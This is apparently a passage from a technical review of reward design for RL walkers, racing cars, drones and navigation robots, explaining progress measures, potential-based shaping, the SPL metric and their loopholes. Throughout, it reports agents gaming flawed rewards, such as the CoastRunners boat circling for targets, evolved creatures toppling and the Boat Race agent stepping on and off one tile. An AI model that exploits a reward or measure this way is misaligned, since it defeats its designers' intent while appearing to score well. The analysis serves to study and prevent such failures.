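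Direct and potential-based rewards differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct rewards, high weights led training to favor posture over running. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Policies trained with potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to the weights.

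The size of the rewards helps explain this. At ten times its tuned weight, the direct reward for an upright torso gives up to 50 per step, while following the command perfectly gives 15. A robot that only stays upright receives the direct reward on every step, but the potential form gives it no continuing reward, however high the weight.

The version they used doesn't exactly guarantee an unchanged best policy, because they left the discount factor out of the shaping formula after finding that it made learning unstable. The learner itself still used γ = 0.99. As with any plain progress reward, this leaves a small extra reward on every step, equal to 0.01 times the posture score. Even at ten times the tuned weight, that adds at most 0.1 per step for an upright torso, so the incentive to pose instead of running is tiny.

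The direct rewards did keep the robot closer to the target height of 0.6 metres. It averaged 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping. A designer who needs the robot to stay at 0.6 metres, for example to fit under something, should reward the height directly. If the height is only a hint about how to run, potential-based shaping lets the robot depart from it. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and one learning algorithm, but it suggests that the main benefit of potential-based shaping for walkers is easier tuning.

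### Displacement as fitness in evolved bodies

Some researchers evolve walkers instead of training them step by step. A program creates a population of bodies and controllers, gives each one a single score called its *fitness*, and makes altered copies of the best. Because the body can change too, evolution can exploit the measure of progress in ways that a robot with a fixed shape can't.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). He scored the creatures by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

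A tower 2 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, moves that centre about a metre sideways when it topples. Over a ten-second test, this gives an average velocity of 0.1 metres per second. Measuring net displacement doesn't stop the fall from earning reward, because the centre of mass doesn't move back afterwards. But the tower can fall only once, so the same fall would average only 0.01 metres per second over a 100-second test.

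Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. The problem also appears in newer work. In *Centralized and Decentralized Control in Modular Robots and Their Effect on Morphology* (2022), fitness was the straight-line distance between a robot's start and end points over about 20 seconds. This often led to somersaults or simple falls, so the researchers gave the robots 2 seconds to fall before they started measuring.

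Replacing a flawed measure can introduce a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues also describe Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve jumping creatures. Krcah first measured fitness by the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how high the creature raised the block that had been lowest at the start. This time, creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off the ground and tipped over, swinging their foot into the air, and scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping.

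The main ways to score walking are by path length, displacement and final position relative to a target. The table shows the scores of four imaginary creatures in metres, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Creature | Path length | Displacement | Distance gained in the target direction | Greatest distance from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks 2 m straight towards the target | 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
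| Runs once around a circle 5 m long | **5** | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Walks 3 m at right angles to the target | 3 | **3** | 0 | **3** |
| Topples towards the target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the distance gained in the target direction favours the creature going the right way. The greatest distance from the start gives the circling creature credit for reaching the far side of its circle, but no more for further laps. Sims used this measure to favour straight swimming over circling. He also gave more weight to velocity near the end of the test, so that a creature couldn't do well with a single push at the start.

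Later researchers have combined these measures. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) starts with the angle between the robot's displacement and the target direction. A robot that barely moves can also have a small angle, so the fitness also counts the distance gained in the target direction and favours a short path. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) includes a term that is highest when the path length equals the displacement, meaning the robot has moved in a straight line.

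*Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) penalizes path length. Robots had 60 seconds to reach a series of target points. Their fitness was based on the distances between the points they reached and their progress towards the next one, minus 0.1 times the length of their path. A robot that reached two points by the shortest route, about 2.83 metres, scored about 2.54. One that took a route twice as long to the same points would score about 2.26. The detour lowers the score much less than reaching the points raises it, but going in circles can only lower the score.

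## Racing

Racing on a track means driving the same circuit repeatedly, so the designer has to reward laps without also rewarding loops that make no progress around the track. The best-known failure to do this comes from a video game.

### CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning algorithms could race, assuming that a high score would go with a good race.

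The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because this score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course in the normal way.

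OpenAI suggested letting agents imitate human players, asking people to rate episodes, or training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward, such as one for finishing. All three add information that the score lacks. However, an agent trained on games that mostly give small penalties for leaving the road might treat leaving it as a minor mistake even where it is dangerous. A more direct fix for a boat race is to reward progress around the course instead of hitting targets.

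### The Boat Race grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a game small enough to work out by hand. A boat moves on a ring of eight tiles, and every second tile has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. An episode lasts 100 steps. The designers judge the boat by its net clockwise movement, a score hidden from the agent.

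In a full lap, the boat takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. The boat can also enter an arrow tile, step back off it and enter it again. Each round takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, also 0.5 per step.

| Behaviour over 100 steps | Arrow tiles entered | Visible reward | Net laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving laps | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
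| Stepping on and off one tile | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the boat starts on a tile without an arrow, both behaviours earn the same reward at every step: +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. Their returns are therefore equal under any discount factor or time limit, so training a learning algorithm on the visible reward does not favour laps.

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies on the hidden score, and all ten drove round the track as intended. They then gradually changed each network's weights, looking for behaviour as different as possible that still collected as much visible reward. Three of the ten searches ended with a boat stepping on and off a single tile and making no net progress, a change that would not have shown up in the visible reward.

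One fix is to subtract 3 points whenever the boat steps back off an arrow tile in the direction opposite to the arrow. Stepping on and off the tile then loses 2 points each time, while a clockwise lap still earns 4.

### A lap is also a loop

Leike and colleagues observe that the Boat Race reward is not potential-based. But a potential that depends only on the boat's position wouldn't reward laps either. Suppose the designer numbers the tiles clockwise from 0 to 7 and uses each tile's number as its potential. Without discounting, the first seven moves of a lap earn 1 each, and the eighth, from tile 7 to tile 0, loses 7, so the lap earns zero in total. The same is true of any other function of position, because it returns to its starting value after a lap.

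Designers get round this by unrolling the track into a long line:

distance covered = completed laps × length of the track + position on the current lap

With the lap count included in the state, the boat is at 8 after one lap instead of 0, and moving backwards cancels exactly the reward from moving forwards. The unrolled distance can therefore serve as a potential. The designer keeps its final value in the sum, as with Ant's x-coordinate, because the whole objective is to go as far as possible.

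The curl test from shaping theory can't detect the difference. On the ring of eight tiles, any two-step paths with the same start and end earn the same progress. Without discounting, every curl is therefore zero, but a lap still earns 8. The test works by adding up small loops, and no sum of small loops makes a lap around the hole in the middle of the track.

Measuring progress by subtracting track positions gives the wrong result at the finish line. On a 1,000-metre track, a car that moves from metre 995 to metre 5 has advanced 10 metres, but subtraction gives −990. Worse, a car that reverses over the line from metre 5 to metre 995 appears to gain 990. The usual remedy is to add or subtract a full track length whenever the apparent change exceeds half a lap. A bonus for finishing a lap can also go wrong if a car can reverse over the line and cross it again. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement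 Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026) gives its bonus of 1 only for a full lap.

*MicroRacer* (Asperti and Del Brutto, 2022) describes CarRacing-v0, an older training environment that rewards a car for covering the track and does not count laps. The environment divides the track into N tiles, gives 1,000/N points for each tile visited, subtracts 0.1 points per frame, and ends the episode once the car has visited every tile. A car that covers the whole track therefore scores 1,000 minus a tenth of the number of frames, so it must finish within 1,000 frames to reach the usual pass mark of 900.

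### Centreline progress in Gran Turismo

For real tracks, designers measure position along the centreline. This idea predates its use in reinforcement learning, and *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) traces it to model predictive contouring control, a planning method that repeatedly computes the controls that give the most progress along a reference line while staying within the track's limits.

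Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it in a PlayStation simulator known for its realistic physics. At each step they projected the car's position onto the centreline, which means finding the point on the line that corresponds to where the car is. The reward was the increase in distance along the line since the previous step, minus a penalty for touching a wall:

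r = progress now − progress one step ago − c × speed² (the last term only during wall contact)

The researchers wanted short lap times, but lap time is a sparse signal, so they rewarded progress along the track instead. Over a long enough period the two aims agree, because a car that covers more of the track in a fixed time also has shorter laps.

*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári and Palkovics, 2025) derives the same progress reward from a display that racing drivers use in practice, which shows how many seconds they are ahead of or behind an earlier lap at the current point on the track. If the earlier lap followed the centreline at a constant 20 metres per second, a driver who covers 1.5 metres in 0.05 seconds gains 0.025 seconds, because the reference car needed 0.075. With a constant reference speed and fixed time steps, the time gained in each step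 is progress, rescaled and shifted by a constant.

How closely the progress reward matches lap time depends on the discount factor, γ. Fuchs and colleagues used 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for another, with ten decisions per second in training. That gives an effective horizon of five to six seconds, while a lap takes more than a minute. Suppose a risky line through a bend gains 3 metres now but loses 10 metres eight seconds later, because the car leaves the bend too slowly. At γ = 0.98 the later loss counts as only 10 × 0.98⁸⁰, or about 2 metres, so the agent takes the risky line and ends up 7 metres behind. At γ = 0.99 the loss counts as about 4.5 metres, so the agent avoids that line. Fuchs and colleagues accepted some short-sightedness because a shorter horizon made it easier to work out which actions had led to which rewards.

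Short-sightedness matters most before bends, where braking gives up progress now to avoid losing more later. Without the wall penalty, the learned policies didn't brake at all and ground along the walls in sharp curves. A small fixed penalty for each contact had no effect, and a large one made the agent brake fully and stand still to avoid contact. A penalty that grew with the square of the speed worked, probably because it rewards partial improvement. A car that brakes but still touches the wall at half the speed gets a quarter of the penalty, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same until the car misses the wall completely.

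The results were better than any human's in the data, which held the personal best laps of players in past online competitions.

| Car and track | Agent | Fastest human | Median human | Players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audi TT Cup, first track | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 52,303 |
| Mazda Demio, first track | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 28,083 |
| Audi TT Cup, second track | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 52,335 |

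Although the reward measured progress along the centreline, the agent didn't drive along it. It entered bends from the outside, cut to the inside and drifted out again, following a wider curve that a car can take faster. Before a hairpin on the second track, it began braking about 100 metres early. The remaining bias towards immediate progress was evidently too small to spoil the driving. But each policy had learned only one car and one track, and when Fuchs and colleagues moved the first policy to the second track, it got stuck in the hairpin.

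Braking can still be slow to learn. Bári and Palkovics trained an agent in another simulator, TORCS, with only the screen image as input. The agent completed its first full lap after about 10 million steps, including around 4 million to learn to brake for a single hairpin. It took about a billion steps to reach a professional driver's lap times.

### Shortcuts and jumps

Projecting a car's position onto the centreline measures its progress even when it has left the track. A car that drives 30 metres across the grass and rejoins the road 90 metres further on therefore receives 90 metres of progress for 30 metres of driving. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) adds a penalty equal to the time spent with at least three tyres off the track multiplied by the car's speed, which is in effect a penalty for each metre driven off the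 course. In the example, at equal speed and with progress counted in metres, this penalty would have to exceed 2 per metre to make the grass less rewarding than the road. The same reward also penalises wall contact, because a car can bounce off a wall to change direction quickly.

A simpler method is to end the run when the car crosses the track boundary. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) replace the progress reward with −1 on any step that takes the car over the boundary, then reset the car to a random place on the track. The car therefore earns no reward for the distance it would have skipped.

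The projection can also jump without the driver cheating. Suppose two straights run side by side, joined by a bend, and lie 300 metres apart along the centreline but only 20 metres apart on the ground. If the software searches the whole centreline for the nearest point, a car that slides past the halfway mark between the straights gains 300 metres in one step. It keeps the gain unless it slides back. Searching only near the previous projection prevents the jump.

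Tight bends produce a milder version of this effect. A car driving 5 metres inside a centreline of radius 10 metres gains 2 metres of progress for each metre it drives. Total progress over a full lap is always the length of the track, but an agent with a short horizon overvalues the inside line.

Clipping rewards can leave a car with a net gain from position errors that would otherwise cancel out. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) rewards speed and the number of waypoints passed since the last step, penalises stalling, and clips the total for each step to between −20 and 50. Clipping helps to stabilise training. However, if a fault in the projection ever gave a car +40 for jumping forward and −40 for jumping back, clipping would change the −40 to −20, so the two jumps would add 20 to the car's total reward instead of zero.

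### Which reward makes a faster lap?

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared several rewards on a simulated car a tenth of normal size. All of them gave 1 for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing. The differences lay in what the agent earned on the other steps:

- The distance reward gave 0.5 per lap, spread out in proportion to progress along a reference line.
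- The cross-track and heading reward gave 0.04 × V cos θ − 0.004 × d, where V is the speed as a fraction of the maximum, θ the angle between the car and the line, and d the car's distance from the line as a fraction of the track's width.
- The steering reward subtracted up to 0.01 for turning the wheels, on the theory that the fastest path is usually the one with the least steering.

The reference line was either the centreline or a precomputed path of least curvature. The agent adjusted the steering of a conventional controller that followed a precomputed racing line, so that the car could avoid obstacles. Each agent drove 1,000 test laps with obstacles in random places.

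| Reward | Lap, empty track (s) | Lap, obstacles (s) | Laps completed, obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish and crash only | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Distance, centreline | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Distance, least curvature | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Cross-track and heading, centreline | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Cross-track and heading, least curvature | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Steering | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

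Every extra term made the car faster than the bare reward did, but the table's other results are hard to interpret. On the empty track, switching to the line of least curvature cut the lap time by a second with one reward and added a second with the other. The conventional controller alone lapped the empty track in 7.2 seconds, faster than any version with learned corrections.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the distance reward did worse overall because it considers only position, not velocity. This is not very convincing, since a change in position over a fixed time step is a velocity. The sizes of the rewards may matter more. A car at full speed along the line earns 0.5 from the cross-track and heading reward in 13 steps, as much as the distance reward gives for the whole lap.

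The two rewards also treat loops differently. V cos θ measures speed parallel to the centreline, so a car on the outside of a bend earns more for the same stretch of track. If it drives forward round a half-circle of radius 6 metres and reverses along one of radius 5 metres, it gains π × 6 − π × 5, or about 3.1 metres, and ends where it started. Progress along the centreline would be exactly zero. The loop earns far less per metre than driving on, so an agent is unlikely to learn it, but it is still a positive reward cycle before the small penalty for straying from the line.

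Czechmanowski and colleagues used a centreline-progress reward to train a policy entirely in simulation, then raced it on a physical one-eighth-scale car on an L-shaped track 17 metres long and 1 metre wide. Its best lap was 0.078 seconds faster than that of a state-of-the-art planning controller and 0.286 seconds faster than that of a human who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. Ilie and colleagues note that this policy learned to drift, sliding through bends with the tyres past their grip limit, although the reward had no term for it. They trained their own racing policy to drift, then retrained it to recover cars that had lost control. In simulation, the retrained policy recovered almost three times as often as a standard path-following controller.

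### When speed is enough

Some designers reward activity rather than progress, and their cars still complete laps. MicroRacer is a simple car-racing environment for teaching reinforcement learning, and its only positive reward is the car's speed. On an open field, a car could therefore earn as much reward by driving in circles as by making progress.

MicroRacer rewards distance driven, but its rules make it difficult to earn reward by driving in circles. The episode ends with a penalty if the car leaves the track or goes too slowly, and the car can't turn sharply at high speed. On a narrow track, the car has little choice but to follow the road, so distance driven is nearly the same as progress. This would no longer hold if the road were wide enough to circle in. Asperti and Del Brutto chose the reward to teach students that hand-tailored rewards can push an agent towards poor strategies.

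*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious example. At each step the car earns five times the square of its throttle setting, which runs from 0 to 1. The formula contains no measure of progress and needs no map. The car can't brake or reverse, and touching a wall ends the episode, so the car forfeits any reward it would have earned later. The only explicit penalty is for swinging the steering from one extreme to the other between steps.

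A physical 1/10-scale car averaged laps of 9.1 to 9.6 seconds on three unfamiliar tracks, 12% faster than a human driver. Adding a penalty of 1 for collisions made the policy overly cautious. In simulation, the policy with the penalty completed only one lap on one unfamiliar track and none on another, while the policy without it completed all ten laps on both.

Here the walls may not rule out circling. With the stated wheelbase of 0.3 metres and maximum steering angle of 0.36 radians, the car's turning circle is about 1.6 metres across, and the reported deviations imply that the simulated track was about 2.5 metres wide. In theory, the car could earn the maximum reward by circling in place at full throttle, but training led to laps instead. This may be because the policy has no memory and receives only the distances to the walls ahead, so steering towards open space, which it must learn to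 avoid crashing, also takes it along the track. The result shows that a reward for activity can work very well in the right surroundings, but it depends on training not leading to circling.

### Racing drones through gates

A drone racing course is a series of gates in a fixed order. The usual reward is the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate, as with the corridor robot and its door. When the drone passes a gate, the next one becomes the target, so the same reward works over multiple laps. Researchers used rewards of this kind to train Swift, which Ilie and colleagues describe as the first system to beat champion human pilots using only its onboard sensors.

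In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared the progress reward with a sparser one that gives points for passing gates and completing laps, but not for getting closer to the next gate. They used a figure-of-eight track and a more complex one, with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced the drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The table gives the share of 50 three-lap runs that each lone drone completed in simulation, and its average lap time.

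| Track | Progress towards the gate | Gates and laps only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure of eight | 100% (4.76 s) | 100% (5.29 s) |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | 0% | 98% (5.72 s) |
| Complex | 98% (5.68 s) | 94% (6.42 s) |
| Complex, obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On a clear course, the progress reward produced laps 10% to 12% shorter. With obstacles, drones trained with it never completed a lap. Pasumarti and colleagues say this is because the formula discourages the drone from moving away from the gate. The drone earns back on the return the reward it loses by backing off, so the formula doesn't make the detour a bad choice. But the detour is hard to learn, because a drone that has never got past the obstacle experiences only the loss.

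Competition helped more than either reward alone. Pasumarti and colleagues trained two drones against each other, giving 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for completing a lap first. The resulting policy won 91% of its simulated races on average. Against the drone trained on progress, it won all 50 races on the clear figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the clear complex track. In real flights, with only three races per pairing, the competitive and progress-trained drones had the same average win rate across all opponents, partly because another drone flew erratically and made the competitive drone crash.

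The competitive policy also slowed down when it had nothing to gain from speed. On the complex track, it averaged 5.9 metres per second while its opponent was still flying and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. A progress reward would have kept rewarding speed after the crash. If the obstacles are fixed, a designer could keep the progress reward and measure distance along a route planned around them, but Pasumarti and colleagues point out that such a route does not help once the obstacles move.

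## Navigation and driving to a destination

An obstacle between the drone and the next gate is a special difficulty in drone racing, but a robot crossing an unfamiliar building usually has a wall between itself and its goal. The designer of a progress reward therefore has to decide how to measure the remaining distance.

### The reward for reaching a point

Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, trained simulated robots on a task called point-goal navigation, using 3D scans of real buildings. The agent knows where the target is relative to itself, but it has no map. On each step it can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it chooses to stop within 0.2 metres of the target, and it fails if it has not done so after 500 actions. The reward for each step is

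r = d(before the step) − d(after the step) − 0.01

with an extra 10 for reaching the goal. Here d is the *geodesic distance*, the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal.

If the route is 10 metres long and takes 40 forward moves and 10 turns, the agent earns 10 for the distance and 10 for arriving, and loses 0.5 for the 50 steps. Its total is 19.5 without discounting. Walking in a circle earns nothing for distance and loses 0.01 per step.

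*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same reward with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward formula leaves out this discount, so compared with potential-based shaping, it subtracts an extra 0.01 times the remaining distance at every step. Ten metres from the goal, this extra penalty is 0.1 per step, ten times the explicit time penalty.

### Counting detours

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent took a sensible route. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore recommended a measure called *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. The score for one attempt is

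S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average over all attempts. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. So does one that takes the shortest route in half its attempts and fails in the rest.

SPL penalises circling even when the training reward barely does. If the agent on the 10-metre route first walks a circle 10 metres in circumference, it needs 40 more forward moves and 36 more turns. Its undiscounted reward falls from 19.5 to 18.74, or about 4%, while its SPL falls from 1 to 0.5. An agent trained to maximise speed might walk 50 metres before stopping at the goal, which would give it an SPL of 0.2. If it never stopped, it would score 0. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score because SPL counts only distance.

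Wijmans and colleagues also put SPL into the reward, replacing the fixed bonus at the end of the episode with 2.5 times the agent's SPL. An agent that reached the goal by a path twice as long as the shortest one therefore received 1.25 points instead of 2.5.

Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result in unfamiliar buildings. A year later, Savva and colleagues measured the scores in the table on two collections of scanned buildings, after training the learned agents for 75 million steps.

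| Agent | SPL, Gibson | SPL, Matterport3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns towards the goal and walks | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Learned, without a camera | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Conventional mapping and planning | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Learned, with a depth camera | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The agent that simply walked towards the goal had a success rate equal to its SPL, so it reached the goal only when a nearly straight path led there.

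Wijmans and colleagues continued training for 2.5 billion steps. Their best agent, which had a perfect sensor for its own position and heading, reached an SPL of 0.948 on the Gibson test buildings, close to the score of an agent that knows the shortest route. Without that sensor, an agent with a colour camera reached 0.15 after the same amount of training. The 2020 Habitat competition made the task more realistic. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that the winner scored 0.21 and reached the goal in 28% of attempts.

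### Straight-line and geodesic distance

Suppose a U-shaped wall, 8 metres wide and 6 metres deep, opens towards the agent. The agent starts in the middle of the opening, and the goal is 1 metre behind the closed end. The table gives both distances to the goal, in metres, from several places.

| Place | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 7 | 14.1 |
| Inside the U, against the closed end | 1 | 17.3 |
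| Tip of one arm | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Outer corner at the closed end | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |

Walking straight ahead earns 6 points if the reward is straight-line progress, but loses 3.2 if it is geodesic progress.

If straight-line progress is the whole reward, the agent gets 6 points for stopping at the wall and 7 for reaching the goal, so without discounting it should go round the wall. But at γ = 0.99, with steps of 0.25 metres, the best policy is to stop at the wall, which has a discounted return of about 5.4. Going round has a return of about 4.6, even if turning takes no time.

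A bonus of 10 for arriving makes going round the better choice, but the agent may never learn to do it, because once it has learned to walk to the wall, it has to give up about 7 points of progress to get back to the tip of an arm. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (Singh and Makhabel, 2026) describes this failure in a simulated maze for a two-legged robot 25 centimetres tall. With a reward based on straight-line distance, the robot walked towards the goal and pressed against the nearest wall.

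The designer can instead use the negative of the straight-line distance as a potential, with a final value of zero, and add the resulting shaping reward to a reward for arriving. The best policy is then still to go round the wall, but the agent gets an immediate reward for each step towards it, which can slow learning.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment, agents had to find a gap. Among agents with the 7-by-7 view, three of ten runs using the straight-line potential never learned the task, compared with one of ten without shaping and none with the shortest-route potential. After training, these agents ran out of time before crossing the lava in 23% of episodes with the straight-line potential, versus 6% with the shortest-route potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a 2026 drone experiment that used distance rewards without the potential-based formula. At 9 metres per second,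 the drone succeeded in none of its flights with straight-line distance and in 44% with shortest-path distance.

### Doing without a map

Computing geodesic distance requires a map of every wall and opening. A simulator already contains this geometry, but anyone who wants to train a robot with this reward in a real building has to survey the building first. The agent doesn't need the map, and after training it can work in new buildings without any reward. Measuring SPL also requires such a map. *ReMemNav* (2026) points out that the evaluation software computes the shortest route, which the agent never sees.

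Singh and Makhabel placed ten waypoints along the known path through their maze and rewarded progress from one to the next. The full route was worth 50 points, and reaching the goal was worth another 100. The trained policy solved the maze in all of its last 100 test episodes, but the waypoints are useful only in that maze.

The reward also included a bonus of 0.02 for each step on which the robot moved forward, to discourage it from standing still, and a small penalty for turning. These terms create a positive reward cycle, because a robot moving slowly round a tight circle at its maximum turning rate gains 0.0125 per step. But that adds up to only 7.5 points over a full episode of 600 steps, far less than the robot gets for finishing.

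*Keeping Your Distance* (2019) proposes a method that needs neither a map nor waypoints. The agent attempts the same goal twice, and the place where the attempt that got closer to the goal ended is used to estimate where agents get stuck. The reward then encourages the agent to approach the goal and stay away from that place. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) argues that avoiding such places can create new dead ends, so the method can't guarantee a solution. It suggests measuring distance by the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal, which would include turns as well as forward movement.

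Many recent navigation systems avoid the problem by learning from recorded routes instead of a progress reward. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) trained robots to imitate the commands of human drivers. The goal in each training example was a point that the recorded robot later reached, so training didn't require computing a shortest route.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model that can navigate to a point, follow instructions, search for objects and track people. Its developers trained it to predict the next eight waypoints of recorded or generated trajectories. But agents trained on geodesic progress are still useful as components. For example, the system in *Memory Over Maps* (2026) locates an object, then uses a DD-PPO agent to navigate to it.

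### Driving

For a car, the counterpart of geodesic distance is the distance left along the route. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend this measure in their review of rewards for self-driving cars, but most of the designs they discuss use something simpler. The review lists five papers that measure progress by the distance travelled in each time step and eight that use velocity. Only two use the distance to the destination, and at least one of those measures it in a straight line.

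A reward for speed may do little harm on a road without junctions, since the car can only keep moving by following the road. But at a junction, the car has no reason to take the correct exit, because it earns as much for driving away from its destination as for driving towards it. If the car is instead rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the destination, it loses reward for taking the correct road when it must first drive away to reach a bridge.

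Other designers choose a target speed and penalise the car for deviating from it. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the target is often fixed and based on the speed limit, without regard to traffic or weather. They also describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the penalties for not making progress add up to more than the penalty for a collision, the car gets a higher total reward by crashing than by waiting.

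*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), which covers mobile robots for warehouses and factories, gives a reward that could favour crashing over waiting. On every step, the robot loses 1 point per unit of distance from the goal. It also loses 1,000 points for a collision and gains 2,000 for arriving. If the unit is a metre, a robot that waits forever 10 metres from the goal loses a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points at the stated discount factor of 0.99. A robot stuck further away would do better to crash, if a crash ends the episode and we ignore a smaller reward for facing the right way. If the robot can find a way to the goal, going there is much better than either waiting or crashing.

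A penalty for distance can also make a car stand still. Plessen (2017), in *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing*, considers a reward that subtracts the distance from the target position and the error in heading on every step. If the car is already at the target position but needs to face 90 degrees to the left, it has to drive away and come back because it can't turn on the spot. Driving away adds a distance penalty to the heading penalty, so if the time limit is short enough, the car loses less reward by staying where it is. A penalty on distance alone can have the same effect when the car has to drive around an obstacle.

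Rewarding the change in distance removes the running penalty, but it would still need a success bonus to make the turn worthwhile. Plessen preferred a penalty of 1 for every step until the car reached the target, with an unlimited penalty for crashing. That reward was too sparse when the car also had to arrive at a given speed, so he added limits that brought the car closer to that speed as it approached the target.

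### Searching for an object

An agent looking for a refrigerator in an unfamiliar flat doesn't know which direction leads to it. In a simulator, the designer knows where the refrigerator is and could still reward geodesic progress toward it. But at a junction between two unexplored corridors, the reward would then depend on luck, and an agent that sensibly checked the wrong corridor would lose points. Qwen-RobotNav addresses a similar problem in generating examples of searching. Shortest paths to the object didn't look like realistic searches, so it uses routes that choose branches at random and turn back at dead ends.

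Designers can instead reward *coverage*, the amount of the building that the agent has visited or seen. Wijmans and colleagues did this in a separate exploration test, where the agent received 0.25 points for each new 1-metre cube it entered. It kept these points if it turned back, but received none for re-entering a cube. In another test, the agent had to get as far as possible from its starting point. The reward was the change in its geodesic distance from there, so returning to the start cancelled any reward it had gained.

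Coverage therefore rewards activity, but only up to a limit. A flat with 60 such cubes to enter offers 15 points in total, and the agent earns nothing for going around the living room again. As with other rewards given once per place, the agent needs a memory of where it has been, and it can delay finishing to collect the remaining points after it has found the object.

Exploration can also prepare an agent for other tasks. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) reports that two agents trained to explore, using 1/500 as many camera frames as DD-PPO, did better at point-goal navigation than two earlier exploration systems.

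Some novelty rewards depend on what the agent sees instead of where it has been. For example, the agent might earn more the worse it predicted its next camera image. In an ordinary room, its predictions improve and the reward fades. But if the room contains a screen showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next image. At 0.05 points per surprising image, watching the screen for 500 steps would earn 25 points, compared with 15 for exploring the whole flat, so the best policy would be to stop in front of the screen. A coverage reward avoids this problem because new images on the screen don't create new places to visit.

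Agents now find the object in most attempts on some tests, but not by short routes. *SkillNav* (2026) reports a success rate of 75.9% and an SPL of 0.432 on the HM3D v0.2 set of scanned buildings, using a method that needs no training for the task. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of about 0.57 in successful attempts, which corresponds to paths nearly twice as long as the shortest route. Some of the extra distance is unavoidable, because SPL compares the agent with one that knew where the object was from the start. *SkillNav* attributes part of the inefficiency of earlier systems to detours and repeat visits, which its method reduces by marking the agent's past behaviour on its map.

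## Robot tasks without a distance: learned measures of progress

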